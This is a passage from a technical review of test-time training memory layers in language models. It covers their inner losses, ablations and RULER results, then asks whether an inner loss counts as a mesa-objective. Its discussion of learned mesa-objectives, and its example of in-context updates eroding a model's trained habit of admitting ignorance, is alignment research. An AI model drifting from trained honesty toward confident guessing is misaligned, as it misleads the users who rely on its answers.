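Here x₀ stands for the embeddings and Conv for the trained mixture. The inner loss is the negative dot product of the memory's output and v, so the update is the Hebbian rule. The fast weights are the last matrix in each MLP, which every transformer already has, so developers can add the method to an existing model. An update takes effect only after its chunk ends, which prevents the future tokens in the target from leaking into the predictions. The designer makes information about the next tokens available, but the outer loop still decides what the target is, so this inner loss is closer to that of a TTT layer than to that of TTT-E2E. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing either the mixture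 or the projection made results worse.

They continued training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 35 billion tokens, once with the fast weights and once without. They then tested both versions on RULER, a set of long-context tasks such as finding hidden facts.

| Length (tokens) | Without fast weights (%) | In-Place TTT (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 | −0.5 |
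| 8,000 | 94.1 | 95.6 | +1.5 |
| 16,000 | 92.1 | 92.7 | +0.6 |
| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 | +0.6 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 | +4.4 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 | +2.2 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 | +2.2 |

The advantage peaks at 4.4 points at 64,000 tokens and is 2.2 points at the two longest lengths, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. Two other models gained between 0.4 and 2.7 points. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the updates. In the Qwen3-4B tests, Feng and colleagues capped the norm (overall size) of each update at 0.00001 to keep the memory stable. With chunks of 512 tokens, a 128,000-token text allows about 250 updates, so the total change to the matrix could have a norm of at most about 0.0025, spread over millions of entries. Running the same trained model with its updates switched off would show whether such small changes matter, or whether the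 benefit comes from the outer loop's changes to the starting weights, as the early lead of TTT-E2E does.

Ouyang and colleagues reran the method with much less extra training, between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens. The scores below are RULER averages for lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, on a different test setup from the one above.

| Model | As released | More training, no fast weights | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
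|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT scored below the released model every time, but in the three larger models extra training without fast weights lowered the score by a similar amount. Compared with that control, In-Place TTT raised the score of one model and slightly lowered the scores of three. Feng and colleagues used many times more training data, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

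The last column shows the method Ouyang and colleagues propose, whose name stands for test-time training with next-token prediction. They reject the full next-token loss because its gradients would have to pass through every adapted layer, which is slow and hard to run in parallel. Their target is a trained projection of the layer's own hidden state (its internal representation of the text so far) after the model has read the next token. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B that changed only the target, this target beat three mixtures of neighboring positions by at least five points at every length.

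How the memory fits the target mattered even more. Before answering, TTT-NTP solves a squared-error regression over the prompt in one step. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced this with a Hebbian write toward the same targets, Llama's average fell from 59.7 to 12.6, because a few frequent keys dominated the result. So the gap between TTT-NTP and In-Place TTT in the table may be partly due to the solver as well as the target.

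### How far matching the losses goes

In TTT-E2E, the outer loss is the average of the inner losses the model incurs as it reads a text. This removes a problem with learned targets, which let the earlier one-number memory reach an outer loss of 0 with an inner loss of 9. TTT-E2E has no target for the outer loop to adjust, so the model can only get a low outer loss by predicting well at each step, which is also what the inner loss measures. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess which inner task will be useful.

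The inner and outer losses use the same formula but on different text. An inner update lowers the loss on text the model has already read, while the outer loop trains the model to predict the text that follows. Lowering one loss usually lowers the other, because documents tend to keep to one subject and style. When it doesn't, the outer loop can still adjust W₀ and the frozen layers, which determine how an update on one passage changes the model's predictions for the next.

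A larger difficulty is that developers rarely release a language model straight after pretraining. They train it further on example dialogues and with reinforcement learning, so that it answers questions, admits ignorance and declines some requests. After that, the base objective includes more than next-token prediction, but a TTT-E2E memory would still minimize the next-token loss on whatever text arrives.

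Suppose further training has taught a model to say "I don't know" 95% of the time when it lacks the facts, and that W, now about 2.94, controls this probability. The model then reads a thread in which people in the same position make confident guesses. With a step size of 1, the first guess lowers the probability to 88%, the second to 75% and the third to 59%. The first guess moves W by 0.95, 19 times as much as the 0.05 an admission of ignorance would have moved it. The next-token loss produces the largest updates where the text differs most from what the model would have written, including where it departs from behavior the model's developers trained into it. These updates are correct for predicting the rest of the thread. Whether they change what real models do is an empirical question.

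The model's own output is less of a problem, at least in principle. TTT-E2E also trains on the text it generates, one chunk at a time. If the model in the example samples its replies from its own probabilities, W rises by 0.05 95% of the time and falls by 0.95 5% of the time, so the average change is zero. Sampling methods that drop unlikely words break this balance and make the model more confident in what it already tends to write. Tandon and colleagues used such a method to generate 8,000-token continuations of books. The TTT-E2E continuations were more predictable to another language model, Qwen-3-8B, than those of full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable. Tandon and colleagues used only base models and put instruction tuning and reinforcement learning outside the scope of their work.

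Developers could run this further training with the inner loop switched on and compute its objective after the inner updates. The outer loop might then find starting weights from which the model learns a document's facts without adopting its habits. But the inner loss would still be next-token prediction and the outer loss would not, so the two would no longer match, even in form.

There is evidence that predicting all text equally well is a poor way to serve a user with a particular question. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place TTT on questions about long chat histories, using an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 33.4% without the method and 33.6% with it. Strengthening the updates from the chunks that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while strengthening the updates from all the other chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. In-Place TTT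 uses a learned local target, so this isn't a test of the full next-token loss, but that loss doesn't distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text either. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* cites a 2026 finding that a next-token inner loss improves memorization but helps less with tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Wu and colleagues keep the inner target and change the step size. They scale each chunk's update according to how much probability the model's output layer, applied to that chunk, gives to the words of the user's question. This improved accuracy on both of their benchmarks, but the method needs the question before the memory is written. Without one, it goes back to weighting every chunk equally.

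## Whether the written loss describes what the memory does

The three cases above differ on who should choose the inner loss, but all are based on the idea that the loss describes what the memory is for. On a more sceptical view, the loss is only a way to derive a layer. A designer differentiates the loss and codes the resulting formula, which for a matrix memory with squared error is the delta rule. The running model never needs the value of the loss, and another designer could have derived the same formula in a different way.

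### Several losses, one layer

The best example is the theorem by Sun and colleagues that the updates of a matrix memory can add up to the Hebbian sum. Its conditions are W₀ = 0, a step size of 1/2 and batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient at the starting weights. The proof takes three lines, with sums running over the tokens s from 1 to t:

∇ℓ(0; xₛ) = 2(0·kₛ − vₛ)kₛᵀ = −2vₛkₛᵀ

Wₜ = 0 − ½ Σ ∇ℓ(0; xₛ) = Σ vₛkₛᵀ

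zₜ = Wₜqₜ = Σ vₛ(kₛ·qₜ)

The last line is linear attention, which weights each stored value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. Linear attention is usually defined as ordinary attention without the softmax, with no reference to a loss.

The layer also doesn't determine the loss, because a batch step from zero uses only the slope of the loss at an output of zero. Squared error, the dot-product loss −2v·y (where y is the memory's output) and −2v·y − ‖y‖² all have the slope −2v there, so they give exactly the same layer. The third is a strange loss, since a memory could lower it without limit by returning ever larger numbers.

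Their second theorem covers transformer attention. It replaces the small network with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages stored values, weighting each by the similarity between its key and the query. If the similarity of a key k and a query q is e^(k·q), the estimator's output is exactly softmax attention. "Training" this learner only adds the new token to a list, so it involves no weights, gradient or inner loss.

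These equivalences can also support the opposite view. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) summarizes work that treats linear attention, DeltaNet and softmax attention as different ways of solving the same regression from keys to values. In this view, linear attention is a crude memory that fits its data as if the keys never overlapped. Deciding which description is better takes evidence about how trained models behave, because a proof that two formulas are equal can't favor either one.

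### Four findings against the memory reading

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, collected such evidence and concluded that layers with a key-value loss don't work by storing and retrieving values. They tested two designs that use a dot-product loss. The first, LaCT, updates a small network on large chunks of tokens. One version is a language model with 760 million parameters, and another, with 114 million, renders a scene from new viewpoints given two images of it. The second, ViTTT, is Han and colleagues' image classifier, here with 90 million parameters.

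| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image match in decibels (higher is better) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent in the inner loop | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key used in place of the query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

The differences are small and go in both directions, and the table doesn't report variation between training runs.

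Liu and colleagues took trained LaCT models and ran extra gradient steps at test time, without retraining. The inner loss fell, but performance on both language modeling and view synthesis got steadily worse with more steps. They argue that fitting the memory's keys and values more closely should help the model, or at least not harm it.

The one-number memory behaves the same way, although it plainly stores a number. With the target of 6 that suited a single update, a second update on the same token moves the output from 3, the best value for the prediction, to 4.5. The inner loss falls from 9 to 2.25, while the outer loss rises from 0 to 2.25. Liu and colleagues similarly point to a mismatch between the number of steps in training and in use. That explanation fits the small gains that Han and colleagues got from extra passes, since they trained their models with those passes. The drop in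 performance is good evidence that a lower inner loss doesn't mean a better model, but only weak evidence that the model stores nothing.

Liu and colleagues also trained models with gradient ascent on the inner loss. The updates raised the loss, as expected, but the models performed about as well as they did with gradient descent. This looks like the most damaging result for the memory interpretation, since the updates are designed to worsen the fit that the written loss measures.

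For a dot-product loss, though, the result follows from algebra. The loss is −v·f(k), where f is the memory. If the outer loop learns −θ_V instead of θ_V, the loss changes sign everywhere, so gradient ascent with −v is the same as gradient descent with v. The two models then make identical updates and give identical outputs, whatever network f is and however many steps it takes. Liu and colleagues point out that the value projection can absorb the sign. But even the best possible memory with a dot-product loss would pass the ascent test, so the test can't show whether a model is a memory.

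Hu (2026) makes this point formally in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, the closest thing to a published reply. Hu proves a related symmetry that leaves the values unchanged and reverses the sign of the memory's last layer and of the weights that read its output, and concludes that similar performance after retraining cannot by itself establish that there is no memory. Hu also inspected the code for the ViTTT experiment and found that its ascent option reverses the updates to only one of the memory's two parts. The other part, a small convolution, still uses gradient descent.

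Liu and colleagues plotted the keys and queries of a trained LaCT view-synthesis model with t-SNE, which maps vectors to points on a plane and places similar ones close together. The queries lay apart from the keys, and the memory's outputs lay apart from the values. Liu and colleagues argue that the layer can't reliably reproduce what it stored because the inner loop fits the network on keys, while the layer applies it to queries, which are a different kind of input.

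A matrix memory can recall correctly even when its queries lie far from its keys, because recall depends only on the dot product of the query with each key. Suppose the keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the matching queries are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). Each query has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 0 with the other, so the memory returns the right value every time. A mismatch between queries and keys is a stronger concern for LaCT, whose memory is a nonlinear network and may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.

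Using the key as the query barely changed the results, and Liu and colleagues infer that the query doesn't look anything up. However, a memory can retrieve well with a single projection for both keys and queries, as the best version of the TTT layer has. For example, if the message about Marta's train and the later question about it both produce the label "Marta's arrival", the question finds the time. The experiment therefore shows that the models don't need a separate query projection, but it doesn't show what they find with the shared one.

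Researchers still describe these layers as memory. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026), which appeared two months after the critique, describes the inner loss as a way to compress an ever-growing list of keys and values into a network of fixed size. *GradMem* provides direct evidence that such layers can hold specific items. In one of its tests, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. With few pairs, TTT-Linear and LaCT answered 96% to 100% correctly. With more pairs, TTT-Linear averaged 39% and LaCT 63%, although the best LaCT run reached 92%. These results show that the layers can store and retrieve items, but not that the keys and values inside a layer correspond to the pairs in the text.

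### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer a replacement for the memory reading. They consider any memory whose last layer is a matrix W without an added constant, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for the earlier layers. The gradient with respect to W is always the slope of the loss at the output multiplied by φ(k)ᵀ. Adding up the updates for all tokens gives

zₜ = (W₀ + Σ v̂ᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ), where v̂ᵢ = −η ∂ℓ/∂yᵢ

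Here φᵢ is the earlier layers as they were when token i arrived, and the query passes through their newest version. The output is a sum of effective values v̂, each weighted by the overlap of a processed key and a processed query, which is the form of linear attention. This holds for any differentiable inner loss. Momentum only rescales each effective value.

The form is too general to settle the main question. With the dot-product loss in LaCT, v̂ is ηv, which depends only on the token, so the layer is linear attention with extra processing of the keys and queries. With squared error, v̂ is 2η(v − Wk), which includes what the memory returned just before the write. Marta's two messages have the values 40 and 70, but with a step size of 1/2 their effective values are 40 and 30. It is accurate to call the layer a form of linear attention, but the effective value of 30 already includes the correction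 that separates the delta rule from the Hebbian rule.

Liu and colleagues went beyond rewriting and removed the extra machinery from the models they tested, one piece at a time. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above, and a blank means the step doesn't apply to ViTTT.

| Version | Perplexity | Image match (decibels) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Inner loop updates only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
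| No weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | |
| One matrix instead of a deeper network | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 |
| No token-dependent step size | 16.12 | 25.70 | |
| No momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | |
| No rescaling of gradients (plain linear attention) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

With plain linear attention, the language model's perplexity is 0.37 points higher, the view-synthesis model scores 0.21 decibels lower, and the classifier does slightly better. For all three models, the best version updates only the last layer. Several of the simplified versions also process tokens in parallel, which made the layer up to four times faster at test time. For these models, the elaborate inner optimization adds little to linear attention.

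Extending this to squared error without a test would be risky. The largest gain in the ablation of TTT-Linear came from smaller chunks, which let the memory's current contents affect each write. Liu and colleagues say that Titans and Atlas also satisfy their theorems' assumptions, and they expect their findings to carry over, but they had no implementations of either to test.

### Reversing the sign of a squared error

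A reversed sign is harder to cancel with squared error, but the cancellation still works in a single batch step. From W₀ = 0, descent writes 2ηΣvkᵀ and ascent writes −2ηΣvkᵀ, so negating θ_V makes ascent produce exactly what descent did. The cancellation also works from a trained W₀, where ascent needs the target 2W₀k − v instead of −v. The outer loop can provide this target by learning the projection 2W₀θ_K − θ_V.

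The cancellation fails when each gradient depends on the previous update. In the one-number memory W, with a key of 1, a value of 2 and a step size of 0.25, a descent step moves W halfway to its target. An ascent step moves W away from its target by half the gap, so with a target of −2 it increases W.

| Copies of the token read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent, value 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
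| Ascent, value −2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 113.3 |

The first update is identical, but later ones differ. Each descent step multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − 2η‖k‖², which is 0.5 here. Each ascent step multiplies it by 1 + 2η‖k‖², or 1.5, so the memory diverges.

The outer loop could also adjust other parts. The step-size gate can't change sign, because its formula keeps it positive. The targets could change from copy to copy. Targets of −2, 0 and 1 would make ascent reproduce 1, 1.5 and 1.75, but a layer below would have to keep track of what the memory already held. For a single number, the forgetting gate in Titans would also work, since setting α to 1 turns the ascent update into 0.5W + 1, the same as the descent update. In a matrix memory, only what the memory returns for the key being written needs to change, but α shrinks every stored fact. Paul's arrival time would disappear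 whenever the model read about Marta's.

The sign matters less when steps are very small. If each write closes 1% of the gap, ten writes of the same fact bring a memory that descends the loss to 9.6% of its target value, and one that ascends the loss with a negated target to 10.5%. After 100 writes the figures are 63% and 170%. With the typical step sizes and key lengths that Hu measured in each layer of the 760-million-parameter TTT-Linear, the plain delta rule would close between about 0.1% and 4% of the gap per write. Small steps also make the memory slower to replace an old fact.

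Hu trained a small model from scratch with a plain squared-error memory, updating the memory by either descent or ascent. The model read twelve labeled examples from eight classes and then classified a new one. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So training adapted largely but not completely to the wrong sign, as the algebra would suggest. This was a single configuration of a toy task, and nobody appears to have trained a large squared-error memory with ascent.

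### What the updates do in trained TTT layers

In trained TTT layers, the written loss at least goes down. Sun and colleagues tracked it in the first three TTT layers of a 125-million-parameter model. The loss never reached zero, but one update lowered it on the current token, and the gap between the updated memory and the starting weights widened as the model read further into the text.

Hu tested how much this matters for predictions by changing the inner updates of two released TTT-Linear models and leaving everything else as trained. The models then predicted about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace* in windows of 2,048 tokens.

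| Inner update | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the memory's current prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed sign | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Without updates, perplexity is more than four times higher, so these models depend heavily on what the inner loop writes. Reversing the sign of the updates is far worse than not updating. This doesn't contradict the ascent results for LaCT, because Hu's models could not learn a new θ_V.

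The second row is the most direct test of the inner loss. Removing the memory's current prediction, the term that separates squared error from the dot-product loss, raised perplexity by only about 3%. Hu repeated the test with each write rescaled to its original size, and the increase was nearly the same. At least on this text, the updates keep most of their benefit without that term.

One reason is that the loss in the code isn't quite the one in the equations. TTT layers normalize the memory's output before comparing it with the target, shifting and rescaling it so that its d entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Call the normalized output ẑ and the target v′, which in the code is v − k. Then

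½‖ẑ − v′‖² = ½‖ẑ‖² + ½‖v′‖² − ẑ·v′

Normalization fixes ‖ẑ‖² at d, and the memory's weights can't affect v′, so only the last term, the dot product, affects the update. Before training adjusts the normalization, the squared-error loss is therefore equivalent to a dot-product loss on the normalized output, apart from a tiny constant in the code that prevents division by zero. The outer loop then learns a separate scale for each channel, which restores part of the squared-error behavior. In three trained models, Hu found that the term from the memory's own prediction was 25% to 32% as large as the full gradient. In this design, training partly determines how closely the loss behaves like the squared error the designer wrote.

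The updates can still correct mistakes without that term. If the normalized output already points in the same direction as the target, the gradient is zero and the memory writes nothing, which the Hebbian rule would never do. The small penalty in Hu's test therefore doesn't mean that the layers are plain linear attention. The test used a single famous novel that the models may have seen in training, and it didn't include facts that change partway through the text. Hu recommends testing such changes directly, since the delta rule should help most when stored facts later turn out to be wrong.

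### What a fixed loss settles and what it leaves to training

The clearest case is a matrix memory with plain squared error that takes one token at a time. Each write is an error multiplied by a key, so it changes what the memory returns for a query q by

2η (k·q)(v − Wk)

The choice of loss therefore limits what a single write can do. The write doesn't change the answer to a query that doesn't overlap the key, and it moves all other answers along one line, in proportion to the overlap. Since Paul's key overlaps Marta's by half, a message that moves Marta's stored time 30 minutes later moves Paul's 15 minutes later, and no single message filed under Marta's key can move one later and the other earlier. If the memory already returns the right value, the update is zero, whatever the step size. The loss also makes the update depend on the memory's current answer, which the projections can't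 do because they work only on the token. The loss's mixed derivative also affects whether the outer loop can train θ_V.

These limits are looser in more elaborate designs. A chunk of 16 tokens produces a sum of up to 16 such writes, and a window like the one in Atlas adds older tokens to the sum. In a two-layer memory, a write changes how the memory processes every query, so an answer can change even if the original key and query don't overlap.

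Training determines what the memory stores, because the written loss doesn't specify the value or the key. The value could be Marta's arrival time, the sender's mood or a guess at the next word, and squared error would be computed the same way. A model could store each traveler's time under a separate key, or put every time under one key so that the newest replaces the rest. If the outer loop learns keys that don't overlap at all, a memory that starts at zero returns zero for each new key, so a gradient step on squared error with a step size of 1/2 gives the same update as the Hebbian rule.

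Training also determines how strongly the memory writes, and whether it writes at all. If the outer loop learned θ_V = W₀θ_K, the starting weights would return every target exactly. The inner loss would then be zero on any text, and the memory would store nothing even with the step-size gate fully open.

The inner loss applies only to storage. The outer loop trains the layers that read from the memory, and these layers can use a recalled value to raise or lower the probability of a word. A memory that recalls a phone number perfectly could therefore make a model more or less likely to repeat it, and the inner loss would be the same in both cases.

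## Whether an inner loss counts as a mesa-objective

Training decides most of what a memory stores, so the inner loss could count as either the designer's objective or one that the model learned. The distinction matters because the safety argument about mesa-objectives concerns learned objectives. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by several conditions, and a reader can check each against a TTT or Titans layer.

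### The definition, condition by condition

| Condition | What a TTT or Titans layer has | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The system searches internally | Gradient steps, taken as it reads | Yes |
| It searches through a set of candidates | All possible values of the fast weights W | Yes |
| It looks for candidates that score well | Steps aimed at a lower loss on recent tokens | Mostly |
| It represents the objective explicitly | A loss in the code, or only the formula for its gradient | Depends on the code |
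| Training found the optimizer | A designer wrote it | No |
| Programmers did not specify the objective directly | The designer wrote the formula, and training set the projections and gates | Partly |
| The objective ranks possible outputs | The loss ranks possible fast weights | Indirectly |

Gradient descent on weights is enough to meet the search condition, but how much searching the layer does is less clear. Sun and colleagues point out that if a layer computes every gradient at the starting weights, the memory ends up effectively one gradient step from where it began, however long the text is. Over 2,048 tokens, a TTT layer with chunks of 16 takes 128 sequential steps, while linear attention, which is equivalent to the one-step version, takes one. Calling the TTT layer an optimizer therefore raises the question of whether linear attention is one too.

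The layer also never checks whether a step helped. In the earlier example, four copies of one token in a chunk pushed the memory to twice its target, and nothing in the update rule would have detected the overshoot. The Mesa layer by von Oswald and colleagues fits this condition better, because its solver can measure the remaining error and stop when it is small.

Whether the layer represents its objective explicitly depends on how someone programmed it. Sun and colleagues give a short version of their code in which the loss is a separate function and the software works out its gradient. A programmer could replace squared error with absolute error in that function and leave the rest alone. Another programmer could derive the gradient of the squared error by hand and code only the delta rule, so the program would no longer contain the loss. This program and the original would produce the same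 outputs, but the original could meet the definition while this one failed it.

Of the conditions for a mesa-objective, a TTT layer fails the one on origin. Ordinary training can't find the inner loop, which is there at every setting of θ. Hubinger and colleagues discuss two similar systems from reinforcement learning. TreeQN plans by searching a tree of possible futures, and Universal Planning Networks have gradient descent built in, much as a TTT layer does. They call TreeQN an optimizer "by design" and use both systems to illustrate what a network might one day learn by itself.

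"Risks from Learned Optimization" is inconsistent about whether programmers can specify a mesa-objective directly. Its definition says they don't, but a later passage says that hard-coded optimization may allow developers "to directly specify or train the mesa-objective". That passage makes sense only if an objective written by hand can count as a mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network that runs an optimization, and warn against picturing a separate agent inside it. The 125-million-parameter network that Sun and colleagues studied has 12 TTT layers, each with its own memory, projections and loss. If each loss is a mesa-objective, this network has 12 of them, and none directly scores the words the network produces.

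### Three readings

On a literal reading, the layer is a mesa-optimizer and the written loss is its mesa-objective. Google Research's blog post *Titans + MIRAS* comes close to this reading when it describes the inner loss as "the internal learning objective the model optimizes", though it doesn't call it a mesa-objective. A 2022 paper found that small transformers trained on regression problems carry out something like gradient descent as they process their input. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post about it on the forum LessWrong, quotes the commenter davidad, who applied a similarly generous standard to ordinary transformers and called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Training had found the optimizer in that case, so his claim doesn't automatically extend to a layer that a designer wrote.

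The literal reading lets anyone read the objective off the code, but it predicts behavior badly. Hubinger and colleagues care about the mesa-objective because they expect a mesa-optimizer's behavior to follow it, even on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments on extra gradient steps described above, the inner loss fell while the model's predictions got worse.

Under a second interpretation, the designer supplies the optimizer, and the mesa-objective is whatever the outer loop encodes in θ_K, θ_V and the gates. Hubinger and colleagues describe nearly this arrangement when they suggest hard-coding the optimization so that "the learned algorithm provides only the objective function". This interpretation also fits Sun and colleagues' view that the outer loop selects the memory's task.

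It may seem odd to count the gates as part of an objective, since a step size looks like a setting of the optimizer. The algebra supports it, however. If the layer computes all its gradients at the starting weights W₀, the updates add up to

W = W₀ − Σ ηₜ ∇ℓₜ(W₀) = W₀ − ∇(Σ ηₜ ℓₜ)(W₀)

This is a single gradient step on one combined loss, in which each token's error counts in proportion to its step size. Suppose the gate sets a step size of 0.5 for the message about Marta's train and 0.005 for a message about a restaurant. An error on the train time then counts 100 times as much as an error on the restaurant message. When the memory changes between chunks, the equation is only approximate, and it is most accurate when the steps are small. The forgetting gate also sets the strength of a penalty.

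The one-number memory shows why it makes sense to count the projections as part of the objective. Changing θ_V moved the memory's target from 2 to −1. Both versions use the same squared-error formula, but they descend different functions of W, and training determined which one the layer uses. Only defining the objective as that function helps predict what the memory will hold, so the split reading seems the most useful of the three for TTT and Titans layers. Its weakness is that the optimizer and the objective can't be precisely separated. For example, most textbooks treat momentum as part of the optimizer, but a trained momentum gate also affects how much each token counts.

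On the deflationary reading, it hardly matters who set the loss, because an objective over keys and values inside one layer isn't a goal about the world. Hubinger and colleagues give this reading some support. They are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives "generalize to the real world", and they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Commenters on the 2022 paper argued more directly that much of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns objectives that score the real-world consequences of an output, whereas these transformers only fit a small internal model to the data in their input.

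Each inner update changes W and treats the token as given. Marta's thread would be easier to store if she never changed her plans, but no inner update pushes the model to persuade her to keep them, because the gradient doesn't measure how the model's words affect her next message. A typical memory also resets after each sequence, usually without leaving a lasting skill, so Behrouz and colleagues prefer "test time memorization" to "test time training".

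Nostalgebraist, another LessWrong commenter, had a different objection to calling the 2022 transformers optimizers. The LessWrong post quotes his view that the label is "vacuous" for a system that can't adapt to a change of objective, because any program maximizes some function if one can choose the function afterwards. He accepted that the transformers do gradient descent on squared error, but they had no general procedure for taking gradients that could be applied to another loss. By this test, the short version of the TTT code is an optimizer and the hand-derived delta rule isn't.

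The deflationary argument is strong for a matrix memory inside one layer but weaker for TTT-E2E, whose inner loss scores the network's own predictions. TTT-E2E's updates can therefore change how the model writes as well as what it recalls. For every architecture, the argument covers only the explicit inner loss, not what the rest of the network has learned to do.

### Optimizers that nobody wrote

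Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for learned optimizers in transformers that had no built-in inner loss. They trained small transformers to predict the next list of numbers in a sequence. In the simplest task, each list was the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus some noise. In a harder task, the model saw only part of each list, and in another, a small neural network replaced the multiplication. Every sequence used a new random matrix, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence it was reading instead of memorizing one.

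A sensible way to do this is to guess a matrix Φ and reduce its error on the steps seen so far:

L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

They call this the mesa-objective and prove that one layer of linear attention can take a gradient step on it without storing Φ. For example, in the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before. If the guess for Φ starts at 0, the gradient is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40, and a step of size 0.01 moves the guess to 0.4. The prediction after 2 is then 0.8, and the right answer is 1. Linear attention with keys 8 and 4, values 4 and 2, and query 2 gives the same prediction, because 0.01 × (4 × 16 + 2 × 8) = 0.8. Attention can therefore produce the result of a training step without changing its weights.

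The proof shows only that such a layer is possible. To test whether training produces one, von Oswald and colleagues first trained a single layer of linear attention on inputs that paired each item with the one before it. The trained weights matched the pattern in the proof, and the layer's error matched that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting guess, at every sequence length. For networks with six such layers, they found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of 3,200, that behaved almost exactly like the trained model.

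They then studied standard transformers with seven attention layers, which received one item at a time. A linear readout could recover the previous item from the first layer's output, so the network had learned to pair each item with its predecessor. These pairs are the training examples for the inner loss. Readouts from successive layers predicted the next item increasingly well, as expected if each layer continued the optimization. The transformer's error was also close to that of a matching number of optimization steps. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned those steps to minimize error, not to imitate the transformer.

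Another candidate mechanism is an induction head, which finds the most similar earlier item and predicts whatever followed it. Its error should grow quickly as the lists get longer, because close matches become rare. Least-squares fitting doesn't have this problem. For long enough lists, a linear replacement for any attention layer after the first performed nearly as well as the original, which suggests that those layers weren't picking out single matches.

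Another result comes close to a small case of objective divergence. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained models a different task, a list of questions and answers in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The models learned from the examples, but their error rose before it fell. This happened because the learned pairing correctly matched x₁ with y₁ but also matched y₁ with the unrelated x₂. Pairing neighbors was right for every training sequence, but it made the learned inner objective wrong for the new task. Adding one specially trained token between examples improved the results considerably.

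### How far the finding extends

The 2023 experiments are far from language. The data are continuous numbers, the loss is squared error, and the best solution to the simplest task is known to be least squares. Similar errors don't prove that two systems run the same algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside controlled conditions.

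*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, raises several objections that partly apply here too. It accepts that a single layer of linear attention learned gradient descent, but argues that this is unsurprising because one gradient step on a linear regression is a simple operation that such a layer can express. With standard attention, the match was close but not exact. With several layers, plain gradient descent didn't fit, and the researchers matched the models only by using a variant with an extra adjustable number. The post also argues that a language model answering "What is the capital of Germany?" mostly has to identify the kind of question, which looks little like fitting a line. The 2023 experiments used next-item prediction, which addresses the objection that the models had been trained specifically to solve regression problems,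 but not the objection about language.

Later theoretical work narrowed the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training a single layer of linear attention produces exactly one step of gradient descent on the least-squares loss. It also proves that, in general, the trained layer doesn't perform ordinary gradient descent.

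*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a single-layer transformer trained on a classification problem to copy a teacher that used plain gradient descent. The transformer instead learned normalized gradient descent, which rescales each step. This matters for the split reading because the designers specified the algorithm through the training signal and still got a different one. In a TTT layer, the designer writes the update into the code, so training can't replace it, but nothing comparable constrains the other layers.

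For losses closer to those of language models, the evidence so far is about what transformers could do. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proves that a transformer can run gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for training language models. The proof constructs suitable weights but doesn't show that training arrives at them.

### A learned optimizer next to a written one

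Writing an inner loss into one layer doesn't stop training from producing another optimizer elsewhere in the network. The 2023 transformers had no inner loss in their code, but training produced something close to one from ordinary attention layers. Many models with a written memory also contain attention layers or something similar. Some versions of Titans combine the memory with attention, TTT-E2E is a transformer, and a stack of TTT layers closely resembles a stack of linear attention layers.

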